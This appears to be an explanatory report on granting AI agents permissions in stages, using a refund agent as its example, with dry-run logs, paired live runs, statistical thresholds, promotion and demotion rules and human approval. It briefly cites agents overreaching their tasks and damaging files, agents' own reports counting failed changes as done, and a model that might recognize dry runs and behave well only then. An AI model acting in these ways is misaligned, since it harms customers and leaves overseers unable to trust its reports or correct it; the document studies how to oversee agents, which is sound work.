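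Reviewers may approve an agent's work without checking it carefully. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second, and the number of comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth to the last. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period. Yu and colleagues can't rule out that the agents improved, but the drop in comments suggests that reviewers were also looking less closely. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust.

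Reviewers also approve actions that clearly exceed the agent's task. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a design in which users wrote their own permission rules. Of the 148 actions that exceeded the task and still ran, users had approved 133 when asked. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts.

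Having reviewers grade every entry in a dry-run log solves the selection problem. All ten bad refunds stay in the log, so a reviewer who recognizes nine of them measures a failure rate of 9% instead of 1.1%. If the shop knows that the reviewer catches 90% of bad refunds and never flags a good one, it can work out the true rate of 10%. Because grading happens after the run, the reviewer can't correct the agent partway through a ticket. The agent therefore takes its later steps without help, although the fidelity gap still affects them.

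The log's accuracy depends on how carefully people grade it, and a person who has just approved 900 refunds may be no more attentive than the code reviewers were. The shop can test for this by planting bad refunds throughout the log and comparing the reviewer's catch rate early and late. If that rate fell from 90% to 50%, a 2% threshold would require 299 clean entries instead of 165.

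## Adding real runs and widening permissions in stages

The shop wants to know how often the agent would succeed live, but a long clean log shows only how often it passes dry runs. Paired runs connect the two rates. In each pair, the agent handles the same ticket first as a dry run and then for real, and the shop compares the verdicts.

The shop should grade the real run from the payment records and the customer's later behaviour, not from the agent's own report. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) studied 45 real sessions with coding agents and found that 40 of 3,548 requested file changes (1.1%) never succeeded. Anyone who recorded only the requests would have counted all 40 as done. The paper also estimates that 23.4% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended without any independent check after the last edit.

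### A threshold that includes the gap

Call a ticket that passes the dry run and fails live a hidden failure, and one that fails the dry run and succeeds live a false alarm. Then

live failure rate = dry failure rate + hidden failure rate − false alarm rate

The fidelity gap is the hidden failure rate minus the false alarm rate. Leaving out the false alarms, which can only lower the total, gives a safe limit:

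live failure rate ≤ dry failure rate + hidden failure rate

Suppose the shop tolerates a live failure rate of 2% and wants 95% confidence. It could allow 0.5% for dry failures and 1.5% for hidden ones, and split the 5% chance of error equally between them. By the zero-failure rule, it then needs 736 clean dry entries (ln(0.025)/ln(0.995), rounded up) and 245 pairs without a hidden failure (ln(0.025)/ln(0.985), rounded up).

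But every pair contains a real run, and 149 clean real runs would have been enough without any dry runs. If all 245 real runs went well, they would by themselves rule out a live failure rate of about 1.2% or more, and the 736 dry entries would add nothing. A different split doesn't help, because any split leaves less than the full 2% and less than the full 5% chance of error for hidden failures, and so requires more than 149 pairs.

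With this bound, the dry log saves no real runs unless the shop already knows the hidden failure rate, for example from earlier agents or similar tasks. Suppose the shop tests five agents in turn on 149 real runs each and dry-runs every ticket first, which gives it 745 pairs. If none is a hidden failure, the shop can put the hidden failure rate below 0.5% with 97.5% confidence. A sixth agent would then need no real runs, only 245 clean dry entries to cover the remaining 1.5%. The shop must include the pairs from any agent that failed its test, or its estimate of the hidden failure rate will be too low.

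This saving depends on the sixth agent hiding failures no more often than the first five did. A new model could hide them more often if it recognizes the dry run, and the errors in OpenAI's forecasts varied widely even within one series of models. The shop can make a rough check with 29 new pairs, which have a 95% chance of exposing a hidden failure rate of 10%. Few operators seem to have such records. Even in robotics, where simulators are routine, researchers rarely measure whether a pass in simulation transfers to the physical world, according to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026).

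Comparing pairs also treats the agent's randomness as an error in the dry run. Suppose the simulation is perfect and the agent fails at random on 2% of tickets. The two runs of a ticket then fail independently, so about 1.96% of pairs are hidden failures and the limit is nearly 4%, about twice the true rate. Pairs are more useful when the agent fails on the same tickets each time.

### Estimates that combine dry and real runs

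A dry log can save real runs when the shop wants to estimate a success rate and some tickets fail. The method is prediction-powered inference, which treats the dry verdict as a prediction of the live one and uses the pairs to correct its average error:

estimate = mean dry score on *N* tickets + mean of (live score − dry score) on *n* pairs

The estimate is right on average however bad the simulation is, provided the shop picks both sets of tickets at random from the same pool. If the simulation passes 5% too many tickets, the correction is −5 points on average. Bad predictions only make the estimate less precise. If the *N* tickets and the *n* pairs don't overlap, the variance is

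Var(dry)/*N* + Var(live − dry)/*n*

An estimate from real runs alone would have variance Var(live)/*n*. With plenty of dry runs, the method therefore helps only if the differences between live and dry scores vary less than the live scores do.

Suppose the shop's agent passes 97% of 1,000 dry-run tickets, and the shop then runs 200 other tickets both ways:

| | Succeeded live | Failed live |
|---|---|---|
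| Passed dry | 188 | 6 |
| Failed dry | 2 | 4 |

The six hidden failures and two false alarms give a correction of −4/200, or −2 points, so the estimate is 95%. The standard error is 1.51 points, compared with 1.54 from the 200 real runs alone. Adding a thousand dry runs barely reduced the standard error because they missed more than half of the live failures.

The shop can do better by giving the dry scores less weight. *PPI++* (2023) introduces a weight λ:

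estimate = mean live score on the pairs + λ × (mean dry score on the *N* tickets − mean dry score on the pairs)

With λ = 0 this uses only the real runs, and with λ = 1 it is the original method. In the shop's example, the best weight is about 0.53, which lowers the standard error to 1.37 points. Reaching that with real runs alone would take about 252 of them, so the dry runs save roughly a fifth. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives an approximation for when dry runs are plentiful. The number of real runs needed is multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between dry and live scores. A correlation of 0.5 saves 25% of the real runs, and 0.9 saves 81%.

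The shop has to estimate the weight from the same few pairs. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the weighted method can therefore do worse than real runs alone when the correlation is weak. For data that follow a bell curve, the method helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of pairs. That threshold is 0.24 with 20 pairs and 0.07 with 200. The paper also finds that choosing the weight and calculating the estimate from the same pairs tends to produce confidence intervals that are too narrow. It proposes choosing the weight on one half of the pairs, applying it to the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the results. The shop's weight would still be unreliable, because it depends heavily on the four tickets that failed both ways.

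### A test with robots

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested SureSim, their version of prediction-powered inference, on a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items and puts them on a plate or in a box. They ran two control policies on about 120 real objects, built a 3D model of each object, and repeated the trials in a simulator. They scored each trial from 0 for no grasp to 1 for full success. Each estimate used 60 pairs of real and simulated trials, plus hundreds or thousands of extra simulations.

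| Policy and setting | Mean real score | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on one object | 0.25 | 0.70 | Over 25% |
| General policy, four starting positions | 0.83 | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| General policy, three easier positions | 0.98 | −0.05 | None |

For the policy trained on one object, the 90% confidence interval narrowed from a width of 0.187 to 0.16. Based on the published variances, the saving should have been nearly half the trials. The actual saving was probably smaller because Badithela and colleagues used intervals that are valid for any number of trials, which are stricter than the usual approximations.

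The last row matters most to an operator who hopes to promote a good agent. The general policy almost always succeeded from the easier positions, and the simulator couldn't predict the few exceptions. The correction varied twice as much as the real scores did (0.029 against 0.014), so adding simulations would only have added noise. With a strict threshold, the shop faces a more extreme version of this problem. If every dry entry is clean, every prediction is the same, so the predictions can't show which tickets will fail live. Dry runs can therefore replace more real runs when an operator is measuring a mediocre agent than when it is certifying an excellent one.

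The experiment also shows why the pairs and the extra dry runs must come from the same pool. The extra simulated objects came from a different collection, which the researchers had filtered to resemble the real ones. The general policy scored 0.82 in simulation on the paired objects but 0.77 on the extra ones, perhaps because some of them were harder. From these averages, the combined estimate would be about 0.78, although the mean real score was 0.83. The shop would make the same mistake if it took its dry tickets from the whole year and its pairs from last week.

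Badithela and colleagues improved their predictions by simulating 20 slightly different starting positions for each real one and averaging the scores. The shop can dry-run each ticket several times and use the share of runs that pass as the prediction. A ticket that passes 6 times out of 10 should be more likely to fail live than one that passes every time.

### Why refusal needs less evidence

A few failures can justify keeping an agent under review long before a clean log could justify trusting it. If the agent's dry failure rate were 2%, the chance of three or more failures in 41 tickets would be just under 5%, so three failures in 41 tickets are enough to conclude that the rate is above 2%. Concluding that it is below 2% takes 149 tickets without a failure.

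The difference is much larger for dangerous actions. Suppose the shop would tolerate one wrongly deleted account in 10,000 deletions. An agent that met this standard would have a 4.9% chance of choosing at least one wrong deletion in 500, so one wrong deletion in the log is strong evidence that the agent doesn't meet it. To show that the agent does, the shop would need 29,956 deletion entries with no errors.

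Refusing permission also depends on fewer premises than granting it. A clean log entry supports granting permission only if all five premises hold. But if the agent's first write on a ticket is a refund to the wrong customer, neither the refund's outcome nor any simulated write result matters, so the shop only has to believe that the agent would have done the same live.

The dry run itself causes some failures, like the double refund for the lamp, so when a failure follows a simulated result, the shop should replay it on a copy of its systems before blaming the agent. But wrongly widening the agent's permissions is worse than wrongly refusing to, because a refusal only takes up some staff time and the shop can reverse it next week.

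### Promotion rules in use

Companies disagree about whether tests should ever replace human approval. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on a VentureBeat survey of 140 people in August 2026. Among those whose organizations deploy autonomous agents, 32% said they already let certain low-risk agents change live systems based on automated evaluations alone. Another 24% were working towards allowing this within a year. The combined 56% was down from 75% in a July survey, and the share who expected to keep human review had risen from 20% to 42%. The two surveys drew on separate, self-selected groups of readers and panel members, so they don't show how much opinion changed among companies in general.

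In the same survey, 61% of respondents whose organizations test before deployment reported that at least one agent or other language-model feature had passed internal tests and then caused a customer-facing failure in the past year. An organization counts the same whether it had one such failure or fifty, so the 61% isn't the rate at which individual features fail this way. If a company released 20 features a year and each had an independent 5% chance of failing this way, the chance of at least one failure would be 64%.

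*When Should a DevOps Agent Act Without Human Approval*, a 2026 article by Bala Priya C about agents that run software systems, suggests that an agent is ready for more autonomy on a type of action when people approve about 95% of its proposals without changes. Jarmak points out that the article reports no measurement supporting this cutoff, and that the same percentage is weaker evidence in a small sample. If reviewers approve 19 of 20 refunds unchanged, the true share they would reject or change could be as high as 22%, compared with about 6% if they approve 950 of 1,000.

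Even with a large sample, the rule allows one action in 20 to need correction, and those corrections stop after promotion, so it matters how serious they were. Fixing a comma and changing the recipient of a refund both count as one correction. CHAP, a standard proposed by Shahid and colleagues, more usefully distinguishes corrections that keep the agent's intent from those that replace it. The 95% rule is still better than a plain approval rate, which would be 100% for an agent whose every refund needed correction before someone approved it.

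CHAP also defines three modes. Shadow mode is a dry run. In trial mode, the output can take effect, but reviewers check every result. In production mode, the operator decides what to review. The standard sets no thresholds, on the grounds that they depend on the field. Its example promotion check requires a minimum number of tasks, no critical incidents or policy violations, limits on overrides and rejections, an expected range for how often the agent declines to decide, and human sign-off.

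The agent can't cause a critical incident in shadow mode, so for the ban on them to have much force there, the shop would have to count intended actions that would have been critical. In trial mode, the strength of the ban depends on the minimum number of tasks. After 100 tasks with no incidents, the shop still can't rule out an incident rate of 2.9%. Trial mode's main advantage is that it produces real results while someone can still intervene. If the shop dry-runs each ticket first, it can pair the dry run with the real result.

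Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, set out a more exact rule. For each skill, an agent moves from observing to writing isolated drafts, then to proposing actions that a person approves, and finally to acting alone. The system divides its work into windows of *N* outputs and calculates the share in each that needed correction. After the observation stage, promotion requires all of the following:

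- The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- It is also below a fixed limit.
- If the operator has a validated quality scorer, enough outputs in the window pass it.
- A person authorizes the promotion.

The fixed limit and the human authorization are sensible, but the improvement requirement is not a good fit. It rewards learning, when the shop needs to know how low the failure rate is now. Taken literally, it excludes an agent that has never needed a correction, because that agent's correction rate can't fall below zero. An agent with a steady 2% correction rate, measured over windows of 50 outputs, would meet the requirement about a third of the time by chance.

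Weber and Taneja also recommend planting test cases to check that reviewers are still paying attention. In their pilot, a language model scored the quality of written answers to 40 to 60 prompts per condition, and structured material from an expert raised the average score from 0.72 to 0.96. The pilot didn't test the promotion rule, so it provides little evidence about when an agent should act alone.

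*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) focuses on when evidence stops justifying an agent's permissions. It distinguishes whether evidence is valid from whether it applies to present conditions. Results from testing a trading agent in calm markets remain valid during a crash, but they no longer support letting the agent trade alone. The system can then reduce the agent's permissions even though neither the agent nor the policy has changed.

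Under this approach, the shop would attach conditions to its dry-run log: this model and prompt, English-language tickets, refunds up to $100, an ordinary month, and a payment system that always answered "ok". Because of the last condition, the log provides no evidence about refused refunds. Shajari tested reducing and restoring permissions in a simulated trading system. The proposal also lets an agent gain permissions gradually, based on evidence from sandboxes and shadow runs, but the experiments don't test this. The system can also check only the conditions that an operator has thought of.

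None of these rules comes with evidence that agents promoted under it fail less often than others. The rules are best used as lists of what to record and who should decide, and the operator still has to supply the numbers.

### A ladder for the refund agent

The shop can combine these ideas by granting permission one step at a time. Microsoft's *Set autonomy boundaries and human control points* recommends matching an agent's autonomy to how reversible an action is, how much it could affect, and what regulators require. For the refund agent, that might give four steps:

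| Step | What the agent may do | Main evidence for granting it | What takes it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Look up orders and policies | Lookups in the dry-run log, which really ran | Opening records unrelated to the ticket |
| Draft | Propose refunds and emails for staff to approve | A graded dry-run log | More corrections that replace the agent's decision |
| Reversible action under a cap | Issue refunds of up to $100, which the shop holds for a day | Clean real runs from the draft step | Failures in an audited sample, or a new model, prompt or tool |
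| Irreversible action | Delete accounts or pay large refunds | Rarely enough evidence | Staff approve every action |

The dry-run log is the strongest evidence at the lowest permission level, because the lookups really ran. For drafts, the log only needs to show that the proposals are worth the staff's time, since staff can still stop a bad one. A 5% failure rate might be acceptable at this stage.

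The draft step also produces the evidence for the next step. When staff approve a refund, the payment system returns a real reply, so the agent's later steps no longer depend on invented results. The shop should count a ticket as a failure if staff reject the refund or replace the decision, or if the outcome later turns out to be bad. At 100 refund tickets a week, 149 clean real runs take at least a week and a half, plus a few weeks for complaints and card disputes to arrive. Reviewers will miss some bad refunds, so the shop should adjust the required number of clean runs to account for the share they catch, as it would with an automated grader.

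At the third step, a cap limits the damage if the evidence is wrong. With at most 20 refunds a day of up to $100 each, the shop can't lose more than $2,000 a day, even if the agent recognized every dry run and behaved perfectly only during those runs. If the true failure rate is 2%, the average loss is at most $40 a day. Unlike that $40 estimate, which depends on the log and all its premises, the $2,000 limit depends only on the software that enforces the cap. That software should also limit the total per order, or the agent could pay a $300 refund in three parts.

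Holding each refund for a day makes it reversible, because staff can cancel it before the money leaves. Emails also need to be held, or at least use fixed wording, because the shop can't recall an email that promises a customer $500.

Approval and access need separate controls. Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes an agent for managing cloud systems, with one setting for whether it must ask before acting and another for which resources it can reach. If the refund agent's login can't delete accounts, the agent can't delete one by mistake, whatever its approval setting.

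### Demotion

In Weber and Taneja's scheme, a person must approve each promotion, but demotion is automatic because a mistaken demotion does less harm than a mistaken promotion. It only sends refunds back to staff. The system demotes the agent when its correction rate passes a limit, so that a single ordinary error doesn't move it back and forth between permission levels.

Suppose the shop checks refunds in groups of 100 and demotes the agent after six or more failures in a group. An agent at the tolerated failure rate of 2% has about a 1.5% chance of demotion in each group. If its rate jumps to 10%, the chance is 94%. But if the rate rises to only 5%, the chance is 38%, so the rule could easily miss the change for a group or two. Demoting the agent after five failures instead would catch more of these cases but also cause more false demotions.

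The rule works only if someone notices the failures, so the shop has to keep auditing a random sample of refunds after promotion. If it audits one in ten, it will process about 1,000 refunds before it has audited 100. An agent whose failure rate had risen to 10% would make about 100 bad refunds over that period. The shop can react sooner by demoting the agent after a single failure of certain kinds, such as a refund to the wrong customer.

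Demotion must also apply to actions that are already waiting. If the agent issues a refund at 9:00, the shop holds it for a day, and the system demotes the agent at noon, the refund should not go out the next morning under the old permission. In Shajari's design, every authorization carries a version number that advances when the agent's permissions change. The system refuses any action with an outdated number until it is approved again.

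The shop should test these controls by trying to get past them. Jarmak built a queue to hold actions that needed human approval, but an audit found that some scripts let actions through when a required component was missing. The shop can switch off the approval service in a test copy of its system and check whether refunds stop.

### Actions that stay under approval

Some classes of action should probably always require human approval. Jarmak argues that when failures are rare and very costly, an agent may never collect enough local evidence for promotion, even if every result so far has been clean. A limit of one failure in 10,000 requires 29,956 clean entries. At five account deletions a week, collecting them would take 115 years, and the shop will change the agent long before then. Dry runs on stored or invented requests could fill the log faster, but the hidden failure rate would still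 be unknown.

Priya C's article reaches a similar conclusion based on the type of action. Under its approach, changes to production databases, anything that could lose data, and changes to security settings always need approval, regardless of the agent's record. So does any action during a major incident, because a mistake would do more harm than usual.

The main objection to permanent approval is that it takes time and staff can fall into a habit of clicking "yes". This is a serious problem with hundreds of refunds a day, but much less so with five deletions a week, which staff can read properly. Delay matters more in running software, where a failing server may go down before anyone wakes up to approve a fix, than in deleting accounts, where few customers would mind waiting until the next morning.

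The shop can sometimes make an action reversible instead of waiting for better evidence. For example, the agent could deactivate an account at once, and the shop could erase its data 30 days later. Deactivation can be undone, so it can move to the third step, with a daily cap on deactivations. Staff would approve only the erasure, and by then most customers who had lost their accounts by mistake would probably have complained.
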